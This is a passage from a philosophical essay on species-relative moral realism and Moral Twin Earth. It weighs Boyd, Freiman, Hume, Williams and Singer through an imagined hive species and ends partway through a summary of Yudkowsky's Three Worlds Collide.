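4. If they mean different things by "right", they are not really disagreeing when one calls an action right and the other denies it.
5. But they really are disagreeing.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

The evidence for the fifth step is how people would react to an explanation. The traveller on Twin Earth gives up her objection once she hears about XYZ. But if a linguist told the two people arguing about the clinic that different properties had shaped their words, neither would give way. One would still think the money should go to the patients, and the other would still think the promise should be kept.

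Horgan and Timmons call theories like Boyd's chauvinistic for tying the meaning of a moral word too closely to one group's standards. They think the same problem could arise between two humans. Putnam once described a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare, apparently including public schools, was morally impermissible. Both men had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts. If their moral standards really differed, Boyd's theory seems to imply that they were talking past each other, which is hard to believe when they were arguing about whether poor children should go to school.

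A naturalist could instead say that "right" refers to whatever fits the few things everyone believes about right actions, such as that they tend to help people flourish. Then the people of both planets could mean the same thing by the word. But Horgan and Timmons reply that many different moral theories fit these beliefs, so nothing would determine which actions the word applied to. They conclude that naturalists must accept either relativism or that "right" has no definite reference.

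The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty for Boyd's theory. Suppose a hive reformer says that concern for the colony's survival has always governed how her people use "right", and that it shouldn't have, because survival isn't what makes actions right. Boyd's theory seems to imply that she is contradicting herself, but even if she is mistaken, her claim doesn't seem contradictory.

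### Freiman's lions and elephants

Freiman defends moral naturalism by giving a different account of what moral words refer to. He agrees with Geach that "good" has no definite application until we know what kind of thing we are calling good. A good human being is one who functions well as a human being, whatever that turns out to involve. So human nature, rather than the standards of the people using the phrase, determines what "good human being" refers to.

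If the people of Moral Twin Earth have the same nature as us, "good human being" refers to the same thing on both planets. So if the two communities describe the good human being in incompatible ways, at least one of them is mistaken. Freiman compares them to two groups of experts on animal behaviour. If lions are the same on both planets, and one group says that good lions have strong jaws and sharp claws while the other says that they have weak jaws and dull claws, at least one group is wrong.

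Horgan and Timmons stipulated that the two peoples differ in temperament. Freiman thinks that a moderate difference in guilt and sympathy would probably not change what is characteristic of a species, since human beings already vary in how much of each they feel. A drastic difference would undermine the thought experiment. Naturalists hold that the natural facts determine the moral facts, so Horgan and Timmons need two communities with the same natural facts but, according to the naturalist's own theory, different moral facts. Facts about psychology are natural facts, so if the two peoples differ greatly in psychology, a naturalist can accept that their moral facts differ too.

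Freiman then considers such a case, in which evolution has made the people of Moral Twin Earth resemble rational worker ants. They show no favour to their relatives, care nothing for their own lives or pleasures, and have no interests apart from those of their group. Impersonal benevolence would then be part of what makes one of them good, though it is not part of what makes one of us good. "Good human being" would pick out different traits on the two planets. Freiman thinks this form of relativism is harmless, because "good lion" and "good elephant" also pick out different traits and nobody concludes that there are no facts about lions and elephants.

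Freiman is right that a temperament matters if it is strong enough to lead a whole species to a different moral theory. But he doesn't say how large a difference in temperament has to be before it changes what is good for a kind. The people who think the daughter should build the monument may be making a mistake about a nature they share with us, or they may be correctly describing a slightly different nature of their own. Without some way to tell which, we don't know whether they are mistaken, though we know there is a fact about it.

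How well Freiman explains the villager's argument with the worker depends on what they are arguing about. If the villager means that this worker acted badly, both are talking about whether she acted as a good worker would. If the agent's species determines which moral facts apply, the standard is the same whoever is speaking, so they disagree and the villager is wrong. The villager might instead say that a good person never kills a healthy brother, while the worker says that a good person sometimes must. If the villager is thinking of humans and the worker of workers, they don't disagree. They are like two people arguing about how much a good animal should weigh when one has a lion in mind and the other an elephant.

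Now suppose the villager has studied the hive for years. She agrees that a good worker kills her brothers in the autumn, but she still thinks this drone ought to live, and the worker still thinks he ought to die. The two people who confused lions with elephants would have nothing left to argue about, but the villager and the worker do. Freiman could say that they now merely want different things, but that would explain away the part of their dispute that probably matters most to them.

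A more recent objection concerns Freiman's idea of functioning well. *Moral Twin Earth Strikes Back* (2025) argues that Aristotelian claims about goodness, however attractive, are not rules for using the word "good". Someone who says that a good person need not live in the characteristically human way may be wrong, but they are still speaking English. The article also poses a dilemma. If we describe human functioning in ethically neutral terms, "good human" will apply to the wrong people, perhaps including those who make war on their neighbours. If we describe it in ethical terms, the problem of Moral Twin Earth returns, because each planet would presumably use its own ethical views to decide what functioning well was, and "good human" would again mean different things on the two planets.

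### Shared needs

A defender of Boyd can instead reject the second step of the argument by finding one property that regulates both uses of "right". *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* attributes versions of this reply to Copp and to another naturalist, David Brink, and illustrates it with diets. Before European explorers arrived, people in the Americas lived on foods like potatoes, corn and game, while people in Southeast Asia lived on rice, fish and greens. Both diets supplied what the body needs. A code that aims at the best results and a code of duties might likewise both meet human needs. If so, meeting needs regulates "right" on both planets, and people who argue about the clinic are at least talking about the same thing.

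But the two codes might meet human needs equally well. Then the two communities could know everything relevant and still give opposite answers about the clinic. They would really disagree, because they mean the same thing by "right", but neither answer would be better than the other.

If humans and the hive both use "right" for whatever meets the needs of the agent's own kind, one side in a dispute between them would usually be correct. The worker would then be correct that killing her brother was right, and the villager would be mistaken. But people who call a killing wrong don't usually think they are making a claim about what the killer's species needs, so this reply is most convincing to someone who already accepts species-relative moral facts.

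### Disagreement in plan and about concepts

Several philosophers reject the fourth step, which assumes that people must mean the same thing by "right" to disagree about what is right.

On one view, the villager and the worker disagree in attitude or in plan. If the villager intends to hide the drone in her barn and the worker intends to kill him, they can't both succeed, whatever their words mean. This seems to describe the villager who has studied the hive. But incompatible aims don't always amount to a disagreement, since a fox and a hen have them without disagreeing about anything. The view also has trouble with a villager who reads about a colony that died out long ago, because she has no plans for its drones.

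A more careful version treats a moral judgment about someone as a plan for what to do in that person's position. The villager can have such a plan about a long-dead worker. But the worker's position presumably includes her feelings and needs, so the villager may well decide that if she were a worker, she would kill the drone too. She and the worker would then agree about what a worker should do, and differ only about what they want to happen to the drone.

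Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, this knowledge doesn't settle what to do. If he is right, the villager and the worker could accept the same complete list of moral facts about both their species and still disagree in plan about whether to let the drone live, and moral facts could not resolve that disagreement.

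Another view is that they disagree about which concept to use. Two parents may agree about everything their 17-year-old son can do and still argue about whether he is an adult, because it affects whether they leave him in charge of the house. Likewise, humans and hive workers who ran a town together might argue about what to call "right" because whatever they called right would become law. This explanation works less well for people who don't have to share any rules. The villager would probably not be satisfied if the worker offered to use another word for what she did in the autumn.

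### Elliott and Isserow on differences in belief

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, don't reject these explanations, but they think people from different communities can have conflicting *beliefs* even if their words have different meanings. In one example, Kano seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya objects. But in Kano's language, "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano thinks it is fine to torture beings who can speak, and Sonya thinks it is wrong to torture any conscious being, including those who can speak.

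Elliott and Isserow defend *analytic naturalism*, the view that the meaning of a word like "obligatory" depends on its role in a community's shared moral theory. The moral theory connects "obligatory" with blame and virtue, and also with things outside morality, such as how people behave and what they have most reason to do. If another community had a different moral theory, its word "obligatory" would have a somewhat different meaning.

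Suppose Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory and Kano, whose community has a different moral theory, says it is not. Each statement may be true in the speaker's own language. But Sonya also believes people usually have weighty reasons to give to charity that don't depend on their own interests, and Kano believes they don't. He can understand her on this point without sharing her moral concepts because, as Elliott and Isserow point out, even a society with no morality could have the idea of weighing reasons. So Sonya and Kano disagree about reasons, and their moral theories can't both be entirely true.

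Their explanation requires the two moral theories to be fairly similar. If the people of Kano's world called an action "right" only when it was good exercise, we would say they were talking about fitness. But if the two theories were too similar, the words might refer to the same property. Elliott and Isserow doubt that any case falls between these extremes, though they assume for the sake of argument that some do.

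Elliott and Isserow also reject the charge of chauvinism. Horgan and Timmons claim that, on analytic naturalism, people with different moral theories could not even understand each other's moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that Sonya understands "obligatory" by knowing how her community's theory connects it with other things. She could learn a different set of connections in the same way, and she must be able to do so if she is ever to disagree with her own community. Humans and hive workers could therefore learn what each other mean by "right".

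This is probably the best explanation of the argument about the clinic, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the moralities of two species to conflict and be equally true. Suppose human morality includes the belief that everyone has strong reasons not to kill a healthy brother, and hive morality includes the belief that workers have stronger reasons to do it. Then the two species disagree, but their moralities can't both be entirely true. Species-relative realists can make them compatible by limiting each morality to its own species' reasons, but then the disagreement disappears. It returns whenever someone makes a claim about the other species' reasons, and on the species-relative view that person is usually the one who is wrong.

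### Whether the sense of disagreement is reliable

All these replies try to explain why the people in the examples seem to disagree, but that impression may be weak evidence that they do. Wisdom (2021), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are not stable enough to support any conclusion. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) says he has no firm intuition about such cases, and asks whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would even have disagreed about the permissibility of cutting out the heart of a human sacrifice. He adds that, according to surveys, many people think rival moral communities are not really disagreeing.

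In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their argument against a similar attack by Jorn Sonderholm, who thinks the intuitions are unreliable. Their 1996 article had compared intuitions about meaning with a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Such judgments are often very good evidence, though a linguist may overrule them. Horgan and Timmons also imagined humans and Martians learning each other's languages, trading and mixing socially. They thought the two species would surely translate each other's moral words and have moral debates.

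Villagers and hive workers who traded for long enough would probably do the same. Yudkowsky, who thinks "right" is a bad translation of the hive's word, would have trouble persuading the interpreters. But a translation can be the best available without being exact. The interpreters would probably choose "right" because the hive's word guides action and goes with praise and shame, and the two words might still apply to different actions.

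Intuitions about disagreement also seem strongest when the other people are most like us, as in the dispute between Putnam and Nozick. In those cases a species-relative realist can agree that someone is mistaken, since everyone involved has the same nature. The intuition is weaker for creatures who hardly mind dying, which is where the species-relative realist needs to resist it. So these intuitions count against Boyd's theory of reference more than against species-relative moral facts.

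### Moral aliens

If the villager and the worker do disagree, the villager may wonder why she should trust her own judgment over the worker's. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann calls this the problem of moral aliens. Moral aliens reject our morality on a large scale, but their views are not obviously incoherent, and they have good reasons for them from their own point of view. Realists usually want to say we should keep our moral beliefs when we meet such people. But they also think there is a fact about who is right, and the aliens seem as well placed to discover it as we are.

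In other subjects, disagreement between equally capable judges is a reason for doubt. If two birdwatchers with equal eyesight and experience see the same bird, and one thinks it is a hawk and the other a falcon, both should become less confident. By the same reasoning, a realist who meets moral aliens should perhaps suspend judgment about whether torture is wrong.

Grundmann answers that we can't make sense of the idea that moral aliens are our *epistemic peers*, that is, about as likely as we are to be right, so meeting them gives us no reason to revise our beliefs. Peerhood does seem hard to establish here. The birdwatchers can compare their track records, but any test of how good the aliens are at ethics would rely on moral judgments that one side rejects.

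This is only slightly reassuring, because having no reason to think the aliens are as reliable as we are doesn't give us a reason to think they are less reliable. It would also be odd if people who rejected all our moral beliefs gave us less reason for doubt than people who rejected only a few.

The hive species would threaten our confidence more than Grundmann's aliens would, because its members agree with us about so much. They dislike pain, admire courage and value honesty with one another. The villagers could test the workers' judgment on everyday questions about lying or sharing food, and might find it excellent. The villagers would then have some reason to listen to the workers about the drones. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* argues that evolution gives us no reason to worry about disagreement, because creatures with a history close to ours would share nearly all our moral beliefs,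 and creatures with a remote history would not be our peers. The hive species doesn't clearly belong to either group.

Species-relative moral facts remove much of the problem. If killing a healthy brother is wrong for humans and right for workers, neither the villager nor the worker needs to suspend judgment about her own species. Similarly, knowing what temperature is normal in a hen doesn't make a doctor less sure that a child has a fever. Dogramaci makes a similar point about Street's argument that realists could only have found the moral truth by luck. Her argument requires that creatures who evolved differently would have had beliefs that contradict ours. If they would have had different moral concepts, their beliefs wouldn't contradict ours, so there would be no reason to suppose that most of them must be wrong.

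But this solution can go too far. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, observes that some relativists end up treating all disagreements between communities as faultless, and so as having no "epistemic significance". Yet an outsider can sometimes notice what a community has missed. If a worker who had studied human beings told the villagers that they were neglecting their old people in a way that was bad for creatures like them, she would be making a claim about human morality, and she might be right. A species-relative realist can accept this because the facts about human beings don't depend on who describes them.

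The solution also doesn't apply to a villager who believes that killing a healthy brother is wrong for any rational creature. She and the worker contradict each other, and if moral facts are relative to species, she should give up her belief altogether. Avoiding an awkward disagreement is not a good enough reason for her to do so.

The problem also recurs when human and hive philosophers, each relying on their own kind's moral judgments, reach different theories of what determines the moral facts. Such a theory is meant to hold for every species, so the two can't both be true, even if both groups are coherent and well informed.

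## What members of one intelligent species would owe another

Suppose a branch falls on a hive worker near a human village. She is in pain and can't get free, and a passing villager could lift the branch in a minute. The village and the colony have no quarrel, but they have never traded or made an agreement. Whether the villager owes her help depends on whom human morality protects, which is a separate question from where human morality comes from.

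### Source and scope

Human morality could rest on human nature and still protect other creatures, just as a country's laws come from its own parliament but usually protect tourists as well as citizens. The philosopher Bernard Williams takes a similar view in *The Human Prejudice*, where he says that we have reason to extend our sympathies to other animals and that this concern is already a human disposition. He notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "humane" partly as showing compassion towards "the lower animals".

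Species-relative accounts differ about the villager and the branch. The table lists the likely answer under each account for the villager, and for a worker who finds a villager in the same position.

| Account | What the villager owes the worker | What a worker owes a villager |
|---|---|---|
| Railton: equal weight for everyone affected | Help | Help |
| Lewis: what a species would value if fully informed | Probably help | Possibly nothing |
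| Foot: the standards of one's own kind | Help | Probably nothing |
| Sterelny and Fraser: norms that sustain cooperation | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

On Railton's account, the two species owe each other the same duties if "all potentially affected individuals" includes members of other species. What counts as help may still differ between them. A dying villager would want a rescuer to do everything possible to save his life, while a dying worker might prefer the rescuer to run and warn her colony that more branches were about to fall.

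On Lewis's theory, the answer depends on how far each species' sympathy extends. Humans who could vividly imagine the worker's pain would probably value helping her. Workers start out indifferent to other species, and full information might or might not change that.

A follower of Foot can say that a person who heard the worker's cries and walked on would lack the kindness of a good human being. But a worker who walked past a trapped villager might have no defect, and if she was carrying food to the colony, stopping might even make her a worse worker.

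On Sterelny and Fraser's account, neither the village nor the colony has a direct duty to help the other, because the two do not cooperate. The villagers might still have an indirect duty to help, if people who ignore cries of pain make unreliable neighbours for one another. If the two species began to trade, one set of norms would have to work for both, and those norms might well include a duty to rescue.

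Even if the villager ought to lift the branch, he may not owe it *to* the worker. Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes doing wrong from wronging a particular person. A man who wastes his talents may do wrong without wronging anyone, but if he breaks a promise to his sister, he wrongs her, and she has a complaint against him that nobody else has. Thompson asks what must connect two people for one to be able to wrong the other. If it is a shared social practice, as followers of Hume think, it is hard to explain how we can wrong strangers who share none of our practices. If it is a shared life form, we can wrong any human stranger but perhaps not a hive worker. The villager who walked past would then be a bad human being, but the worker would have no complaint of her own against him.

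### Mercy without return

On Lewis's and Foot's accounts, humans may have duties to the hive species that the hive species does not have to humans. Parents likewise have duties to babies who have none to them, but hive workers, unlike babies, can understand what a duty is.

Suppose the colony raids the village, and each side takes prisoners. Human morality may forbid the villagers to torture their prisoners, while hive morality has no rule about how to treat captured humans. The villagers would then owe the colony's members mercy without being owed it in return.

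The villagers might complain that this is unfair, but that assumes a duty of mercy is owed only in return for something. If they must not torture a worker because of what torture would do to her and what human beings are like, their duty doesn't depend on hers. Many people already think that captors must not torture prisoners of war, whatever the enemy does.

Other human duties, such as returning favours, probably depend on what the other side does. The villagers might be entitled to stop sharing their well with a colony that never shares anything, but they must still treat its prisoners decently. A species-relative theory needs a way to tell the two kinds of duty apart, and Hume suggested one.

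### Hume's powerless species

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means respect for property and agreements. He imagines situations in which justice would be useless, and concludes that people in them would have no duty to be just. Nobody would need property if nature gave everyone more than enough, or if people cared as much about others as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, whoever owns it. A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can find.

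He then imagines a rational species living among us that is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks we would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they would have no property. If we wanted something they had, they would have to give it up at once, and only our compassion would restrain us.

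Hume thinks power matters here, and the case of two farmers with neighbouring fields shows why. If they are about equally strong, each could steal the other's crop but would then have to guard his own all night. Both do better if they leave each other's crops alone, so a rule of property is useful to both. If one farmer could never resist, the other could take his crop without risk and would gain nothing by agreeing to a rule. Hume says such dealings are not really society, because society requires some degree of equality.

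It follows that a species could gain a right to justice just by becoming dangerous. If the weak creatures invented a powerful weapon, we would begin to owe them justice, even though their needs, feelings and intelligence had not changed. Hume would probably accept this, since he says that rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people find dealings with one another useful.

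Hume's own examples show the danger of this way of thinking. People who want to take something from a weaker group have an obvious motive for deciding that they owe it no justice. Hume says that Europeans, because of their superiority over American Indians, were tempted to imagine that they stood to the Indians as humans stand to animals, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, though he thinks women can usually win a share of men's rights through charm.

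Many critics object that Hume leaves the weakest without protection, and his defenders usually answer that the weak still have a claim on our humanity. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) concludes that humanity alone is not enough protection. In Hume's account, any creature's suffering can move us, even if we expect nothing in return. But people mostly act on such feelings for family and friends, and Hume gives no reason to call someone vicious for going no further. A powerless species would therefore be safe only while its neighbours happened to feel kind.

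Hope (2010) argues in *The Circumstances of Justice*, against Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, that Hume's account of when justice applies does not assume that justice is a matter of mutual advantage. But even if Hope is right, Hume says plainly that creatures who can't resist us fall outside justice.

Levy and Peart (2004), in *Sympathy and Approbation in Hume and Smith*, find a better answer in Adam Smith. They say that for Hume we sympathise with those who are like us, whereas sympathy as Smith describes it leads us to treat others as equals. Smith's sympathy produces a generosity that serves the same purpose as Hume's justice, even where no contract is possible. For a species-relative realist, this is partly a dispute about human psychology. If Smith was right about human sympathy, human nature might require us to respect a powerless species' belongings as well as to treat it gently.

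Neither view would reassure humans if they were the powerless species. Hume bases gentle treatment of the powerless on compassion, which humans have. If an overwhelmingly strong hive species felt no compassion for us, then on a species-relative version of Hume's view it would owe us neither justice nor gentleness.

### Williams's aliens and Singer's reply

Williams considers what humans should do if a stronger species arrived with good intentions. His essay defends our special concern for human beings because they are human, which critics call *speciesism* and compare to racism. Williams replies that humans are more important *to us*, and that this need not involve thinking they are important from the point of view of the universe, which he thinks has none. He also observes that racists, when challenged, have usually offered further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while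 "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. He admits that this difference doesn't rule out prejudice.

Williams says that so far the only question about other species has been how we should treat them, because no other animal can argue back. He then imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who have been much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that peace requires limits on how far a species asserts itself, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and those who resisted would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already have the ethical concept of loyalty to our species and rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to loyalty to its own.

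Finally, the aliens might conclude that nobody can reform our prejudices and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams doesn't claim that collaborators would have to agree. But people who had already given up their other human loyalties for universal principles could not rule out that their reluctance to die out was one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

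Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, has answered him directly. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide there was no alternative to removing us. Singer adds that if this really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject our tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

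Singer holds that a creature's species has no moral weight in itself. In a Nautilus article, *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), he describes asking his students whether it would have been acceptable for scientists to kill and dissect E.T., the friendly alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for research. They all say no. Singer concludes that moral concern must extend beyond our species, and he holds that pain of the same intensity and duration is equally bad whatever species or planet the sufferer comes from.

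This principle requires equal consideration of similar interests, which need not mean equal treatment. Hopster explains in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019) that a starving human and a starving animal may need different food, but their hunger matters equally. Singer can therefore give less weight to a worker's death than to a villager's if the worker really minds dying less, but not because the worker isn't human.

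Hopster also discusses Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the belief that human pain matters more may rest on an intuition no worse than Singer's own. Hopster answers that intuitions favouring one's own species deserve less trust than some others, because they benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true. He cites evidence that people who favour their own species are more likely to have racist, sexist and homophobic attitudes. This is a reason to be suspicious of species loyalty, but it doesn't show that every form of it is wrong. People who are fiercely loyal to their families may also be hostile to strangers, but it doesn't follow that parents shouldn't care more about their own children.

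Species-relative realism supports Williams on one point. If moral facts for humans depend on human nature, the aliens' morality has no automatic authority over us. Removing us might be right by the standards that apply to them, but it would not follow that we ought to let them do it.

Whether humans should favour humans depends on what human nature supports and on which theory is correct. It doesn't follow merely from the fact that human morality comes from human nature. Railton counts everyone's interests equally, which seems to lead to Singer's conclusion. If removing us really were best, after giving full weight to how much billions of people want to live, the resisters would be wrong. Lewis thought morality should leave room for particular affections, so his theory fits better with Williams's loyalty. Foot's followers would have to decide whether a good human being stands by other humans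 even when a fair verdict goes against them.

Species-relative realism also raises a difficulty for Singer's answer, because both sides might be doing what is right. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. On a thoroughly species-relative view, the same might be true of the aliens and the resisters. Unlike the tiger, though, these aliens have thought about what they are doing, and a resister might have to fight them while admitting that they had made no moral mistake.

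Biology does not settle who belongs to the human side either, if Grau is right. Grau defends Williams by arguing that our loyalty to human beings rests on an everyday idea of "human being" that is much older than genetics. If we discovered that half the people we knew were made of silicon rather than carbon, we would probably still think of them as human. If hive workers had lived in a human town for generations, we might likewise come to see each of them as "one of us", and loyalty to humanity might then include them.

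### What humans could resent

Suppose a worker sees a villager trapped under a branch and walks on. Whether the villager can justifiably resent this depends partly on what sort of creature the worker is. The Stanford Daily's *Who lies within our moral community?* (2019) gives a simple version of a view associated with the philosopher P. F. Strawson. We don't resent an animal that treads on our hand, because it can't understand that we expect goodwill from it. We might cage a dangerous animal, but not as punishment, because it couldn't understand what it had done wrong.

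Unlike the animal, a hive worker can understand such things. *Morality and Rationality* argues that a creature is open to moral judgment because it can think about reasons, whether or not it is human. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a child deserves a different judgment from someone who does it for the television cameras, because they acted for different reasons. The worker also had reasons for what she did, so it makes sense to ask whether they were good ones.

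But if hive morality gives the worker no duty to help humans, they may have been good enough. IEET, an institute that publishes on ethics and technology, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. In it, rational Martians with different emotions would probably have different moral norms. Those norms might appall us, but we could not truly say that the Martians were making an intellectual mistake. The villager would be in the same position. He can be frightened, angry and disappointed, but resentment implies that the worker owed him something, and on this view she may not have.

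A villager has better grounds for resenting a hive worker if she breaks a duty she actually has. Suppose the colony agrees to rescue trapped villagers in return for honey jars, and hive morality requires workers to keep agreements with anyone. A worker who then walked past a trapped villager would be failing by her own standards, and he could fairly resent her for it. If hive morality requires honesty only between workers, the agreement may help the villagers predict what she will do, but they have no right to feel betrayed when she breaks it.

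Humans could still make demands of another kind. The villagers could warn the colony that they would defend their children, and say what would happen to raiders. Such a warning can be justified without accusing the colony of doing wrong. Harman similarly thinks we could fight his beings from outer space without saying that they ought to have spared us.

If the villager died under the branch, his mother would probably think she had good reason to resent the worker. A defender of species-relative facts can say that her resentment is natural but mistaken, like anger at a storm. That reply is not very convincing, because the worker, unlike a storm, understood exactly what was happening. The mother's reaction is some evidence that anyone who can understand another's suffering has at least a small duty to relieve it, whatever their species.

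The hive worker under the first branch might have more to resent than the villager. If human morality required the passer-by to help her, he failed in his duty, even though she would have had no duty to help him. Whether she could resent this on her own behalf depends on whether he wronged *her*, the question Thompson raises. If he did wrong her, a species with a more demanding morality gives others more grounds for resentment.

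### Distrust and tolerance

Some people think that doubts about universal morality are a reason to fear aliens. The novelist Liu Cixin wrote in an afterword that people sentimentally assume any intelligent life among the stars must obey noble moral rules. He thought we should be ready to expect the worst of it. *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019) reconstructs the argument behind this fear. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's beliefs or preferences, intelligent aliens might discover them, just as they would probably discover that nothing travels faster than light. If there are no such truths, aliens are less likely to share our belief that slavery is wrong, and so more likely to enslave us.

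Species-relative realists think there are moral truths to discover, but this gives us little more reassurance about how aliens would treat us. An alien biologist might study human beings and correctly conclude that it is wrong for humans to enslave intelligent creatures, but it would not follow that it is wrong for the alien. We could not rely on the aliens' consciences to protect us either. A worker who didn't care about her duty might leave the villagers alone out of laziness, while a conscientious one would carry out whatever raids hive morality required.

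But the theory doesn't show that another species' morality is hostile to us. A different species might be kinder to outsiders than we are. A universal morality wouldn't have made humans safe either, since people who believed in one have enslaved each other for centuries. We can better judge whether to trust a particular colony by how it has treated outsiders and whether it has kept its promises. Until we have that evidence, the theory gives us a reason not to take the colony's goodwill for granted.

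On this view, what humans ought to do depends on human morality, so it doesn't follow that they should tolerate whatever is right for the hive. If human morality gives weight to any creature's suffering, it may require us to protect drones who dread death, even if the workers who kill them do nothing wrong. We could hide the drones without punishing the workers, as someone might protect a lamb from a wolf without blaming the wolf.

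Williams also imagines benevolent aliens who want to live rather closely with us, but whose faces seethe with what look like worms. Disgust seems a poor reason to turn them away. Hopster reports an argument that disgust is an unreliable moral guide because it evolved to protect us from bad food and parasites. But Williams adds that the aliens might gently set about making the whole world more disgusting to us. Even if our disgust is no evidence of whether the aliens are good, living in constant revulsion would be bad for us, and human morality could reasonably take that into account.

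Williams also doubts that principles shared by every rational creature would tell two species how to live together. If the species were too different, they might manage only a non-aggression pact and separate lives. A colony indifferent to humans might easily keep such a pact, at least until it needed human land.

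## Conflicts of interest that species-relative facts do not settle

Suppose the colony grows until the only place left to plant clover is the field where the villagers grow wheat. The villagers might know every fact about human morality, and the workers every fact about hive morality, without anyone knowing who should have the field.

### Four kinds of conflict

The quarrel over the field is a conflict over a scarce resource. Such conflicts are often the easiest to deal with, because the two sides can split the field or use it in alternate years.

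Relativizing moral facts to species doesn't settle conflicts in which one species' good requires harm to the other. Suppose one species' larvae can eat only one plant, whose pollen makes human children seriously ill. As long as the two species live close together, either the larvae go hungry or the children get sick.

Loyalty can also cause conflict. Suppose a river is about to flood, and whoever controls the sluice gate can send the water towards the village or the colony. If each species has a duty to put its own kind first, a villager and a worker who reach the gate together may have to fight over it, though neither is doing anything wrong. Similarly, two human fathers may each have a duty to save their own drowning child when there is only one lifebelt. The fathers share a morality that may also tell them how to decide, for instance by throwing the belt to the nearer child, but the villager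 and the worker may have no such rule in common.

Finally, one species may want to change the other's nature. Humans who pitied the drones might want to alter the colony's larvae so that they grew up unable to kill their brothers. This might also change the moral facts for the hive.

The table shows what each account would probably imply.

| Conflict | Railton | Lewis and Foot | Sterelny and Fraser |
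|---|---|---|---|
| Both species need the same field | One answer | A separate answer for each side | One answer if they trade, otherwise none |
| The colony's food makes human children ill | One answer | A separate answer for each side | Probably none |
| Each species has a duty to its own kind | One answer | A separate answer for each side | One answer if they trade, otherwise none |
| One species wants to change the other's nature | One answer, if we know whether to count the interests workers have before the change or after it | A separate answer for each side, and perhaps a third after the change | One answer if they trade, otherwise none |

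On Railton's theory, the water at the sluice gate should go wherever it would do less harm. On Foot's theory, a good worker plants the crop that feeds the larvae, and a good human parent burns it. Lewis's theory has much the same result if each species cares mainly about its own young. On Sterelny and Fraser's theory, the answer depends on whether the two species cooperate, and a village whose children were falling ill would probably see little to gain from trading with the colony that caused the illness.

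Two species can follow different moralities without conflict when both can act on them. The colony can kill its drones while the villagers look after their brothers. Conflict arises when only one side can get what it morally ought to pursue. Hou and Green (2023) face the same difficulty in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. They propose values for AI based on what humans need to survive as a species, accept that every other species has its own foundational values, and leave the ranking of competing values as "the next problem".

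### Three species that want to change each other

Yudkowsky wrote the story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate his views on naturalistic metaethics. In it, a human starship meets two alien species, and each species, including humans, finds something about another intolerable.

The humans call one species the Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them when they are old enough to talk and protest. *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the story's first part, traces the practice to ancestors who kept a tribe's children together in a pen. Each parent gained by adding more children, but more children survived overall if the adults culled them, so the tribe punished any parent who spared their own. The species' feelings about honour and friendship grew out of the feelings that enforced this rule, and its word for "good" literally means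 "to eat children". The Babyeaters now have the technology to stop having surplus children, but they choose not to use it because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

The Babyeaters are a harder case than the hive's drones because the children they eat do not want to die. The humans want to respect the Babyeaters' nature, but the children have not consented to being eaten. Foot's theory apparently implies that a Babyeater who spared a child would be defective. Railton's theory counts the children's interests in full, so the eating is almost certainly wrong on his view.

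The Babyeaters try to persuade the humans to eat their own children. They argue that this would speed up human evolution, and that anyone should find this convincing because every species has evolved and wants to survive. Nobody on the ship is convinced. Even if every species has evolved, it doesn't follow that every species has a reason to evolve faster.

The other aliens, the Superhappies, are much more advanced than humans and feel other creatures' pain as their own. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and unhappy love among themselves, and are appalled that humans have not. When the ship's leader, Akon, says that humans have chosen to live with pain, the Superhappies answer that human children haven't chosen it and only want it to stop. The humans have just used much the same argument about the Babyeaters.

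The Superhappies propose that all three species change:

- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious.
- Humans will give up pain, embarrassment and unhappy love, and will also have extra infants and eat them before they become conscious.
- The Superhappies will eat infants in the same way, and will learn to enjoy humour, human art and more complicated pleasures.

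Under the Superhappies' terms, every species gives something up and gets something in return. The humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters less than that. Akon thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms even if they had been the weaker side. But the Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and plan to force the change on them.

The crew then discover that they can make a star explode, which would close the space routes that pass near it. Destroying the star where the three ships met would stop the Superhappies from reaching humanity, but it would also stop anyone from reaching the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. Akon asks the crew whether the human race is worth that, then agrees to the Superhappies' terms.

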